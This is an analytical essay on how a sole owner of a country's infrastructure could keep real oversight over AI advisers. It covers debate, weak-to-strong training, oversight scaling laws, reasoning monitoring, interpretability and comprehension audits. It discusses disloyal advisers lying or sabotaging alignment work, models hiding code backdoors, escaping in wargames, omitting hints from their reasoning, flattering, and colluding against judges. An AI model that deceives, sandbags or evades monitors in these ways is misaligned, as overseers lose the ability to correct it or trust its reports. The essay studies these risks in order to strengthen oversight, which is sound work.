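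In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson points out that once researchers can build AI that is truthful and aligned, meaning that it really pursues what the people it works for intend, the people in charge can have "truthful superintelligent assistants" warn them when they are heading for disaster. He expects them to want this. He can still imagine everyone losing power, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than a few people gaining most of the power, or a catastrophe caused by AI that isn't aligned.

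He also doubts that handing over decisions means losing control. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI could be better in every respect. A loyal adviser would have predicted that cheap winter electricity for the northern towns would cause fish to spoil, and suggested giving the cold stores priority. If control means reliably achieving one's goals, the owner would have had more control by leaving the decision to the adviser.

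Others have made a similar argument about the landowners who lost out in the Industrial Revolution partly because they could not tell what a cotton mill would earn. If they had owned 60% of the capital, and 60% of the industrialists, managers and engineers had worked faithfully for them, they would have known everything their competitors knew and might well have kept their share. An owner with fully loyal agents either learns what the agents know or at least isn't harmed by not knowing it.

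An adviser may not have to be perfectly loyal. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to manage the kingdom. He suspects that a more capable agent would, on average, leave the child better off. He argues that in the many cases economists have studied, self-serving agents usually do their employers only modest harm.

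Cotra's story of an eight-year-old heir who cannot tell a good manager from a bad one is almost the same, but it suggests a gloomier conclusion. This may be because a young king usually has judges, ministers and relatives who would notice if the regent began to steal, while Cotra's heir has no real adult allies. The owner won't have any either once only AI systems understand the ports.

### Loyal to whom?

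Kulveit replied that Davidson should say whom the AI would be loyal to. If the AI systems in the US government are loyal to the government as an institution, Kulveit expects that no human will have real power and officials will rubber-stamp the systems' decisions. If they are loyal to a particular person, such as the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, and he thinks both the state and its citizens would fight this.

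The owner's country is already a personal dictatorship, at least in its ports, grid and payments. An adviser there can be loyal to one person without taking power from anyone who still has it. Kulveit's reply is therefore much weaker against a sole owner than against a modern government. It would be somewhat stronger if the owner were a ruling council, because an adviser could keep serving the council's stated policy long after every member had privately come to dislike it.

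Even a single owner could end up with systems that serve something else. If the owner trains the berthing system to serve the port and the grid system to serve the grid, both will do what they were trained to do, but neither will serve the owner. Davidson asks why the people in charge wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. Nobody could stop the owner from changing them, but the owner would first have to notice the problem.

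Davidson and Kulveit also expect different things from an aligned system. Kulveit means AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. He thinks people could still gradually lose control with such AI, and that only a far more demanding standard, such as AI that carries out what humanity would want after careful reflection, would remove the danger. Davidson says that if AI met even the lower standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. So they disagree partly about how well an adviser must handle an owner's conflicting wishes, such as cheap power and no blackouts.

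*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog post about Kulveit's paper, takes the most pessimistic view. It expects people to lose control even if AI systems never rebel and always understand and follow instructions. Its main reason is competition, which the owner does not face. The post also questions the value of human oversight when the overseers know that they can't make good decisions and that they may lose their jobs if they slow the AI down. Nobody can fire the owner, but the owner may still know that the adviser makes better decisions.

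### How would the owner know?

All of this assumes that the adviser is loyal, and good results are poor evidence of that. Suppose the owner is 80% sure of a new adviser. A loyal one would certainly get through its first year without anyone catching it in a lie. A disloyal one that lied only when a great deal was at stake might do so 95% of the time. After a clean year, the owner can be

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 81%

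sure, by the same reasoning that made a cheering crowd such weak evidence for a harsh ruler. A whole year of good advice has added one percentage point.

Employers face a milder version of this problem with people. Kolt (2026), a law review article on AI agents, uses the law and economics of agency to describe three difficulties: the agent knows things the employer doesn't, has discretion, and may not be loyal. The article also finds limits in the conventional solutions. According to *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, an agent can keep more for itself when its task is complex and opaque, because the employer has more trouble monitoring the agent. Advising somebody about a country's entire infrastructure must be among the most opaque tasks.

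The owner could ask one adviser to check another, or to help build its own successor. Davidson thinks this could go well. People would set millions of AI systems, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, to work on alignment. Each generation would make the next more loyal, provided those systems were loyal enough to try. Otherwise the work would stall, because they would either sabotage it or do only what earned approval.

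How far the owner can trust AI advisers depends a lot on whether each one is more likely to be loyal than the last. If the owner replaces the adviser every month, and each replacement has a 98% chance of being loyal, the chance that all 36 advisers over three years are loyal is 0.98<sup>36</sup>, or about 48%. But if each loyal adviser halves the risk for its successor, from 2% to 1% to 0.5% and so on, the chance that all 36 are loyal is about 96%. Nobody yet knows which pattern real AI systems would follow.

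The owner might also make a good adviser less truthful. Davidson, arguing against his own view, describes companies that stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer flattery and because the truth makes the companies look bad. A sole owner faces no such market, but one who rewards cheerful reports would still train the adviser to flatter. Davidson answers that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that this habit might carry over to matters they can't check. That is possible, and the whole objection depends heavily on whether it happens.

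### A true summary of a million payments

Even a loyal adviser has to be brief. Suppose the payment system handles a million payments a day, and the morning summary correctly puts refusals at a steady 0.4%:

| | Payments a day | Refused last year | Refused this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern towns | 100,000 | 400 (0.4%) | 2,200 (2.2%) |
| Rest of the country | 900,000 | 3,600 (0.4%) | 1,800 (0.2%) |
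| Whole country | 1,000,000 | 4,000 (0.4%) | 4,000 (0.4%) |

Refusals in the north have risen more than fivefold, and the national figure has not moved. The adviser could add a line for each region, but it could also divide payments by industry, by firm size, by time of day and in many other ways. Twenty ways of dividing them, with ten groups each, make 200 lines. A problem may affect only small firms in the north, so the adviser should also look at every pair of divisions. There are 190 pairs, each with 100 combinations of groups, which makes 19,000 lines.

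A machine can read 19,000 lines and report only the odd ones. But if one line in a hundred looks odd by chance on a normal day, that still leaves 190, and the owner has time for perhaps ten. A capable adviser could discard the flukes, but to choose among the real changes it has to know what the owner cares about. It may have to rank a rise in refusals among small fishing firms against a longer wait for hospital supplies or a fraud that cost a bank $3 million, and the owner may never have thought about which matters more. The adviser can ask, which takes up the owner's time, or it can guess, in which case the owner's picture of the country depends on what the adviser supposes they would want to see.

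This is a much smaller problem than a dishonest adviser. A good guess about what to include will usually be enough, and a human chief of staff makes the same kind of guess every morning. But the owner can't spot a bad guess by reading the summary, because every line in it is true.

### Questions the owner would not think of

A loyal AI adviser, unlike a database, would tell the owner about problems they hadn't thought to ask about, such as the ageing transformers. The owner could also ask it a very general question, such as whether they will still be able to change course in five years. People who share Davidson's view find it hard to believe that anyone with a trustworthy adviser would lose control without ever asking this. A government official might get a useless answer if the rules forbade their AI to recommend radical reform. A sole owner makes the rules, so they may be better placed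 than anyone to get a straight answer.

The owner would then have to decide how to act on what the adviser reports. The adviser might report that the present pricing rule carries a 12% chance of a national blackout within four years, and that the alternative would cost $200 million and close two fishing harbours. The owner would understand this but have no way to judge whether the 12% is right or whether a third plan would save the harbours.

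*Principal Costs*, a paper on company law, uses the term "principal competence costs" for the costs that arise when investors make honest mistakes because they lack talent, information or expertise. Even a firm with a single investor, and so no quarrels between investors, bears these costs. Investors delegate to managers to avoid such mistakes, but much research on companies concerns the danger that managers will serve themselves instead. A loyal adviser removes that danger, so the owner's own mistakes become the main reason to stay out of a decision. The better and more loyal the adviser is, the more the owner loses by insisting on deciding.

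A warning also does not help if the owner chooses not to act on it. An owner may want to be rich for life and not mind who controls the ports afterwards. If the adviser warns them that they are giving up control permanently, they may tell it to carry on, and a loyal adviser would presumably obey.

### Wishes that come from the advice

An adviser can also influence what the owner wants, because people work out their aims partly by hearing what is possible. For example, it can truthfully tell the owner that fishing has supported the northern towns for three centuries and employs 4,000 people, but also that fishing loses $30 million a year and most young people there want other work. An owner who hears about the jobs first may decide to save the fleet, while one who hears about the losses first may decide to retrain the crews. Either way, the adviser then faithfully carries out a decision it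 helped the owner reach.

Kulveit makes this point about whole societies. He objects that economists treat people's preferences as given when culture largely sets them, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes what people want. As an example, he says that anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money influence the thinking of one of the richest men in the world. Davidson replies that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, so they will still control the culture that shapes them.

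Ownership is less of a safeguard here than it sounds, because the owner would need some idea of what they would have wanted without the advice. Even an adviser trying to be neutral has to mention one fact before another, and that order could sway the owner. To limit this influence, the adviser could give the case for each option at equal length, or send the owner to spend a week in the north. I expect a loyal adviser would do this for large decisions, but no owner could go through it for the hundreds of small ones that settle most of what happens to a town.

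### If loyalty were certain

If somebody proved that the adviser was completely loyal and always would be, the owner would no longer have to worry about lies, flattery or concealed mistakes. Weber's problem of the ruler who is a dilettante among experts would largely go away, because these experts would keep no secrets from the owner. The owner would also get early warning of most dangers.

Even a loyal adviser could be wrong, especially about rare events such as a grid collapse. The owner would still give incomplete instructions and have conflicting wishes. The country would still depend on AI systems during a shutdown, although a loyal adviser would probably be the first to suggest paying for crane crews. But if the adviser's loyalty were certain, Davidson would be mostly right, because none of these problems is a reason to think the owner would lose control over most outcomes they care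 about.

### Judging arguments instead of the work

Nobody can yet be certain that AI advisers could understand the system for the owner, so the owner needs a way to check an adviser that knows more than they do. Researchers call methods for this "scalable oversight".

The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. Suppose one system claims that the day's million payments add up to $812 million, and the other says this is false. The first must then state a total for each half of the payments, and its opponent picks the half it thinks is wrong. They keep dividing the disputed half in the same way. After 20 rounds one payment is left, and the owner only has to compare that payment with its receipt. This exposes a false total, because whenever a total is false,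 the total for at least one of its halves must be false too.

In theory, a judge capable of only simple checks could use debates like this to settle an enormous range of problems. But *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions whether these are the right problems, since an AI system's advantage over people probably lies less in faster calculation than in knowing facts about the world that people have not learned. The owner can settle a debate about payments by checking a receipt, but a debate about how the fishing towns would respond to a new tariff comes down to one system's knowledge of those towns, and the owner has nothing to compare that knowledge with.

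People may also fail to follow the argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a person may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are too complex for them to reason about, or that the debate may run too long. It proposes that the AI systems try to settle their disagreement, with each free to adopt the other's view, and that the judge then check what they agreed on. This helps an owner only if the systems haven't agreed on a mistake.

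In weak-to-strong training, a less capable overseer labels examples for a more capable model, in the hope that the model learns what the overseer meant without copying its errors. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as good as GPT-2. On many language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model, though worse than when trained on correct labels. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes other approaches, including one that splits a hard judgement into simpler ones that people can make and combines the results.

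### What the experiments found

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the early results for debate as mixed. Short debates about reading passages did not help judges in 2022. Debate did help in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one.

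Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play four games in which a weaker model oversees stronger ones, and rated the models by Elo score, a system first used for chess players. With a gap of 400 points, the weaker player should win one contest in eleven if the scores alone decide it. At that gap they estimated these chances of successful oversight:

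| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw that a stronger model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the stronger system improves. Debate does best by far, but its 51.7% is only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. More encouragingly, more skilled judges did better in debates, and more skilled debaters did not mislead judges more often.

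Engels and colleagues also studied a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so three steps with an 80% chance each have a combined chance of 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51%. Smaller gaps between models make each step more likely to succeed but require more steps. Some number of steps therefore gives the best overall chance, but even that chance may be too low.

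These are games in which every overseer was an AI model. The hidden flaws were often obvious to people, and a model that pretends to escape may behave quite differently from one that could really escape. The debates also depend on the debaters competing, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Carro and colleagues provide the most useful recent evidence about people. They asked each of 507 participants to pick the true one of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic, such as mirror life or the history of supersonic aircraft. One group then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI consultant, which argued for the true statement half the time and for the false one the other half. Their accuracy went from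 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The result favours debate, but only narrowly. The percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap at the end could easily be chance too. The debate group also started below 50% accuracy, worse than a coin toss, and had more room to improve. Participants still gave wrong answers more than 40% of the time, on questions that human experts can answer.

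The consultant experiments also don't show how well people would do with a loyal adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people today mostly use AI as they do in these experiments, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, but that the experiments make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. In earlier experiments with people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A loyal adviser wouldn't argue for the wrong answer half the time or obscure evidence. The experiments measure how well people do when they don't know whether the adviser is loyal, which is the owner's situation.

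An owner who wants several opinions would do better to take a vote than to hold a discussion. Carro and colleagues combined participants' choices into group votes weighted by confidence. The accuracy of these votes rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the participants after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Panels of AI judges worked much better when they combined different models. In panels of seven copies of one model, a judge that was right but in the minority gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while a minority judge that was wrong switched to the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. With a mixture of models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. A group of AI advisers might therefore still help the owner, provided they aren't all copies of the same model.

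### What a weak check is worth

Suppose the owner judges the adviser's proposals about as well as those participants did after a debate, and so is right 58% of the time on a question with two possible answers. Suppose also that the adviser is right 95% of the time, and that the owner's errors and the adviser's are independent. Over 1,000 decisions, an owner who always followed their own judgement would, on average, correct 29 of the adviser's mistakes and wrongly overrule it 399 times.

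The sensible policy is never to overrule the adviser, even if the owner has some doubts about its loyalty. If a disloyal adviser always gives the wrong answer, the owner should still follow the advice unless they think the adviser is at least 39% likely to be disloyal, because at that point its overall accuracy drops to 58%. So an owner who reviews every proposal carefully, reasons correctly and has not been deceived will still approve everything, including a lying adviser's proposals, which makes the oversight nominal.

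The figures give every decision equal weight. If a wrong approval could destroy the grid and a wrong refusal causes only a week's delay, the owner should refuse more often. Repeated checks could also help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If those rates were 30% and 10%, a false claim would get through one check at most 40% of the time, and five independent checks at most about 1%. But the checks aren't independent if the same person makes the same mistake in each one.

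None of these methods seems ready for the job. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the evidence for debate is mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank oversight methods for agents in everyday use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that current training often relies on human feedback, which is expensive, or on feedback from other AI models, which is sometimes exploitable. Debate still appears to be a research method. Anthropic's monitor does screen agents' actions every day, but that is mostly one AI system checking another.

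### Reading a model's reasoning and looking inside it

The owner could also try to see how the adviser arrives at its advice. This may be much easier than understanding the ports, because checking the adviser's honesty only requires finding out whether it believes what it says about the berthing plan, not whether the plan is good.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can read it. Wijk and colleagues used such records to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But reading the reasoning explains an answer only if it reflects what decided that answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints into test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

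More capable models will not necessarily be easier to monitor. In its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, meaning that it is harder to tell what the model is doing from what it writes. An owner who supervises AI advisers by reading their written reasoning might learn less from it with each new model.

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model instead of its words. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the standard method taught in schools. This explanation did not match its actual calculation, though the model apparently did not intend to deceive.

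In that example, researchers caught a false account that nobody could have caught by reading the model's words, but it was an account of a sum with two-digit numbers. A berthing plan for four hundred ships is far more complex. If researchers found a reliable internal sign that a model was saying something it took to be false, the owner could use it without understanding the plan, and most of the doubts about loyalty would shrink. They would then have to show that the sign still worked in models more capable than the ones they had found it in.

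### Is nominal oversight of a loyal system a loss?

Davidson thinks that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, and compares human decision-makers to a ten-year-old with big decisions to make. On this view, an owner who approves everything a loyal and better-informed adviser proposes loses nothing of value. The ports do what the owner wants them to do, and the morning reading is a harmless habit. An owner who insisted on real oversight would get worse results by their own standards, including more spoiled fish.

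Someone could reply that deciding is valuable in itself. Many people would rather plan their own lives somewhat badly than have a wise guardian plan them well. This preference seems reasonable for one's own life, but less so for a country's power grid, where others suffer from the owner's mistakes.

A better reason to regret the loss of effective oversight is that it would catch some of the cases where the adviser is replaced by a disloyal one, or makes a serious error about something neither it nor the owner has seen before. As long as the adviser is loyal, nominal oversight usually leads to the same results as effective oversight, or slightly better ones. An owner who has given up effective oversight is like someone who has cancelled their fire insurance and is better off every year until there is a fire. How much the loss matters depends on the chance of disloyalty, which is the number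 the owner finds hardest to estimate.

How the owner gives up control also matters. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says that people could plan for a future they do not control and still have it go well, although its author thinks this would be very hard. He thinks the chances are worst if people lose control without meaning to. One owner might test several advisers for years, write down which decisions they want to keep, and then hand over the rest. Another might stop reading the summary. Both would approve everything, but the first would at least have chosen what to give up while they could still judge the choice.

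The adviser's loyalty could help or harm everyone else in the country. Frederick the Great's officials thwarted his order to free serfs, but other officials have quietly ignored cruel orders. A perfectly loyal system would carry out both kinds, so the people in the northern towns would depend entirely on what the owner wanted for them.

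## How could an owner find out that oversight has become nominal, and repair it?

Approvals, reports and a right of veto look the same on paper whether or not they would change anything. To find out before a disaster whether they would, an owner needs to run small, safe tests.

### Signs an owner can measure

Before the berthing system publishes its plan for the day, the harbour masters could write down where they expect it to put each ship. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar for people who approve an AI agent's work. Reviewers who record their own view first are less likely to drift towards the machine's answer, and the record later shows how often they disagreed with it. The owner should compare the harbour masters' accuracy with that of someone who knows only the usual berths. If nine ships in ten always use the same berth, that person will be right 90% of the time, so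 the owner should count the unusual ships separately.

Explanations of past decisions are harder to check. Suppose a harbour master says, without asking an AI, that the port held a freighter offshore because a storm had backed up the berths. Engineers can test this by running a copy of the system on the same day's records with the storm removed. If the copy still holds the freighter offshore, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. Before the copy runs, staff can also write down what they expect it to do, which tests whether they can predict the effect of a change.

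A third test is to plant known errors in the system's output and see whether reviewers catch them, as Mitchell and colleagues also suggest. An engineer might insert a plan that puts a deep tanker in a shallow berth, while blocking it from reaching the cranes. If the reviewer misses the error, the owner can give them a break, other duties or more training.

The owner should also stop part of the system now and then as a drill. When a drill goes badly, it helps to know why. Gaube and colleagues list what people need to notice a problem and act on it. The crucial reading may not have been on any screen, or nobody looked at it, or somebody saw it and thought it was harmless. Or the harbour master may have understood what was happening but lacked the permission, skill or nerve to stop the cranes. A better screen would fix the first problem, but it wouldn't help someone who is afraid to act.

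### Why a low rate of overrides proves little

It is tempting to count overrides instead, since the figures already exist. But when people disagree with a system less often, the system may have improved or the people may have given up. Suppose reviewers used to override 4% of the port's decisions and now override 1%. If they never overrule a correct decision, either of these histories would fit:

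| | Wrong decisions | Share that reviewers catch | Overrides | Wrong decisions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| Now, if the system improved | 1.25% | 80% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Now, if the reviewers got worse | 5% | 20% | 1% | 4% |

In one case the port makes a quarter as many uncorrected mistakes as before, and in the other it makes four times as many. The owner can find out which is happening by planting 50 faults and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 40, they are probably as careful as before, but if they catch only ten, they have become less careful.

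Testing oversight with planted faults works only if they are about as hard to find as real ones. The test also reveals little about kinds of failure that nobody has imagined. If the staff no longer know what a subtle berthing error looks like, they will have to ask an AI system to invent some, and the test will then depend on that system.

Mitchell and colleagues list signs that are easier to check for because they don't require planting test cases. Reviewers may spend less and less time on each decision while approving as many as before, or spend no longer on complicated decisions than on simple ones. They may stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign is a reason to look closer, but a poor target. If the owner rewards long reviews, people will leave the page open without reviewing anything. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that recording this behavior is a form of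 workplace surveillance, and that an employer can reuse the records to judge staff.

### A minimum that nobody has measured

To use any of these scores, the owner has to decide what score is good enough. Lin and colleagues call the least understanding that still allows meaningful oversight the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Someone above it can find the flaw in an answer that merely sounds right, and can rebuild the reasoning behind a decision under time pressure and without a summary from the machine. They can also tell when a case is beyond the system and somebody must step in. Being strong in one ability doesn't make up for being weak in another, so an average can mislead. A harbour master who scores 90% on the first two and 20% on the third averages 67%, but may not know when to call for help.

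Lin and colleagues describe three practical dimensions of the threshold: people's capacity to check what AI produces, ways of working that keep them thinking, and institutions that support both. The berthing software could, for example, ask a harbour master which constraints matter today before it shows a plan. Staff would probably answer without thinking if the port judged them by speed, so the owner would have to give them time to consider the question and credit them for taking it.

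Nobody has measured the threshold for harbour masters or anyone else. Lin and colleagues define it separately for each field, role and way of using AI, and leave measuring it to later research. The owner would have to find a pass mark for their own operation, perhaps by comparing people's test scores with how they did in later drills. If oversight collapses suddenly, as Lin and colleagues expect, drill results might stay good until shortly before the collapse. A cautious owner would therefore set the mark some way above the lowest score that has so far been enough to do well in drills.

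Lin and colleagues see three remedies when staff are not overseeing a system adequately. The first is to change how people work with the system or automate less of the job. The second is to narrow what each person has to oversee and add a second reviewer. The third is to move the responsibility to people who can handle it. If the owner changes nothing, the staff will serve only as people to blame when something goes wrong.

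### An oral examination for the people in charge

Bodkin and colleagues found that reviewers write fewer comments per line as the amount of code grows. They have designed a "comprehension audit" to test understanding inside AI companies. Auditors examine the people responsible for a piece of work instead of the work itself.

Auditors begin by choosing what Bodkin and colleagues call a contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains a model. Hundreds of AI agents may have worked on it. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, however much of it AI did. The auditors pick some contributions at random and others because they are important or new, or because people seem to have paid them little attention. They study the work without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody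 has time to learn what they should already have known.

The meeting resembles a doctoral thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. Contributors may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. Different people can answer different questions, as long as somebody can answer each important one. The auditors want to know what the team understood when it approved the work, so contributors must disclose anything they learned afterwards.

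How much they have to know depends on the subject. The last column applies the three tiers to the owner's ports:

| Required depth | Subjects | In the ports |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, how the team worked | What the berthing software does when a tide reading is missing |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | How the latest version did in tests, and any odd results |
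| Limited | The inside of the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than experts in general know |

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. A conditional pass means the team must close a gap in a less important part by a deadline. One critical gap means a fail, and the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the auditors have verified that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the pause continues in the meantime. A late meeting also causes a pause, which lasts until the meeting takes place.

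Bodkin and colleagues give an invented example, which they drafted with an AI model and edited. A team has built a program that scores experiments and automatically passes the best result on to other teams. Its leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to an experiment that stops early, he says the program leaves it out, but it actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the finished experiments, so a crashed experiment could be chosen as the best. The team fails the audit, even though colleagues had reviewed every change and the automatic tests had all passed.

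In the other invented case, an engineer passes the audit even though he cannot explain why a test result jumped and draws a weak conclusion from a second run. He passes because he can list the likely causes and admits which parts he cannot justify. The audit penalises people for not understanding their work, and addresses mistakes of judgement in its recommendations.

### How many audits are enough

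The arithmetic is the same as for random checks on single decisions. If a fraction *p* of all contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

To make this chance at least *D*, the auditors need *n* ≥ ln(1 − *D*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up to a whole number. Bodkin and colleagues give these results:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
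|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a quarter of the contributions would fail an audit, the auditors need 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. But if only one contribution in twenty would fail, 17 audits would all come back clean 42% of the time, and the auditors would need 90 for the same 99% chance. At two a week, the pace Bodkin and colleagues propose for a trial, 90 audits would take ten months, during which the ports' software might change every week.

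The table's figures also hold only if failures are independent and auditors recognise them. If auditors overlooked half of the cases in which a team did not understand its work, a true rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and a 99% chance of finding at least one case would take 35 audits instead of 17. Auditors can find more cases than random selection would by looking first where they suspect trouble, as long as they keep enough random audits to see a trend.

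An owner of ports could easily pay for 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting introductory training or the work of giving auditors access. At that rate, 90 audits would take about 4,100 hours of auditors' time, or a little over two years of full-time work for one person.

### Doubts about the method

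Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits in practice, and Bodkin and colleagues call their own grading rules immature. One objection is that every team would fail, because nobody can explain why a large AI model behaves as it does. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the lowest tier does not require that explanation.

This makes the audit feasible, but it leaves out what the owner understands least. The port's engineers could pass every audit and still be unable to say why the model held the freighter offshore on Tuesday. But to pass, they would have to know what information the model receives, which limits it works within and what happens when it fails, which is much more than an owner with a two-page summary knows.

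People might also cheat by cramming or by reading out answers from an AI. The short notice and the ban on AI answers are meant to prevent this, and Bodkin and colleagues want companies to promise that nobody will suffer professionally for a failure. Auditors may go easy on a company that pays them or gives them access. The strongest remedy Bodkin and colleagues propose is a law requiring outside audits by auditors the company doesn't choose. They also expect competition to tempt companies to weaken the audits, a pressure the owner doesn't face.

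A more basic objection is that AI could review AI's work, so people would not need to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown such review to be adequate, and that people should keep reviewing the work until somebody does. This burden of proof is sensible, but it would not persuade an owner who already trusts a loyal adviser.

A trial that found no failures would be as ambiguous as a low rate of overrides, because the staff might understand their work or the auditors might be poor at detecting when they don't. The owner could test the auditors too, by having them assess a team that took over the work only last week. If that team passed, the auditors would probably be missing failures elsewhere.

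### What the owner could change in the system

If a system is too fast or too complicated for staff to follow, more training may not help, and the owner would have to change the system. Good examples of this are scarce, and none involves AI running a country's infrastructure.

The slower machine that Bainbridge proposed is practical in some places. If a harbour master needs half an hour to check where each ship will go, checking four hundred ships a week takes 200 hours, which is work for five or six people. The ships might also wait longer for a berth. Checking a million payments a day, at half a minute each, would take more than a thousand people working eight hours a day. With that many payments, the owner would do better to have people approve changes to the rules, and to let the system act alone only within fixed limits, such as a maximum sum.

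Separating the parts of a system leaves fewer interactions to understand. If the owner divides a hundred parts into ten groups of ten and allows one link between any two groups, the number of pairs that can interact falls from 4,950 to 495, with 450 within the groups and 45 between them. According to Perrow, narrow air lanes reduced interactions in air traffic control in a similar way. But separation also reduces coordination. The grid's system, for example, could no longer signal the port's to idle its cranes when demand for power peaks. The separation also has to hold, and it did not hold for OpenAI's agents.

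Spare capacity gives people time to stop and think. A port that uses 95% of its capacity has only 5% left for clearing a backlog, so it needs 19 days to catch up after a one-day stop, compared with four days if it uses 80%. Running at 80% would require about 19% more berths for the same traffic, and most of the time the extra berths would look like waste. An aircraft carrier's crew makes a similar sacrifice whenever a sailor halts flights over something that turns out to be harmless.

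Keeping a manual fallback requires wages and practice time every year. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI partly because an organisation may otherwise have nobody left who understands the work well enough to oversee it. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial is mildly encouraging, but the owner's crane crews would get as much practice as those doctors only if somebody regularly switched off the automatic cranes.

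### Who could tell the owner to stop?

A failed audit matters only if someone acts on it. In the design of Bodkin and colleagues, managers carry out the pause that follows a failed audit, and auditors check that they do. A review board oversees the auditors and hears appeals. The board could be a regulator, a body that accredits auditors or a department of the company. In the owner's country, all of these people work for the owner, who can cancel any pause at will.

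Such an audit would still help an owner who wants to understand the ports and wrongly believes that the staff do, but it could not restrain one who reads the report and decides that the ships matter more. American nuclear operators keep up their training partly because a regulator can shut down their plant. Mitchell and colleagues advise that nobody should oversee a system if they gain from approving its actions, and the owner gains from almost every approval.

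The owner should take the examination too, under the rule that whoever directs the work and accepts its results must answer for it. The engineers could answer most of the questions, but only the owner could say which of their own aims they would give up to keep the grid running, or what would make them stop it. An auditor who found those answers hopeless would have to report that to the owner, the only person who could employ them.

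Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against relying on the system too much, and interpret, override or reverse its output. The system's design must let them understand what it can and cannot do, though Bodkin and colleagues observe that the law does not clearly specify how much they have to understand. Gaube and colleagues add that such requirements are difficult to turn into measurements, which makes it hard to test whether oversight meets them.

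Even a vague duty has some force when somebody else enforces it, but an owner who was also the regulator would decide whether their own grid was high-risk, whether its overseers understood it well enough, and whether to penalize themselves if the overseers did not. The owner could still use Article 14 as a checklist and test most of its items with planted faults and drills.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators with access much like an employee's. Neither promise covers tests of what the staff understand, according to Bodkin and colleagues, though evaluators with that much access could carry them out. Anthropic also wants governments to make such evaluators compulsory. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by outsiders for four kinds of risk, including loss of control,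 and for a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model, The Decoder reported.

The owner's country would have no such agency. Embedded evaluators would learn a lot, and those from abroad could speak more freely than a harbour master because they would have other employers to go back to. But they would report to the person they were evaluating, who could send them home. AI companies have a milder version of this problem as long as their promises are voluntary, and Bodkin and colleagues doubt that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill are free to expose its failures.

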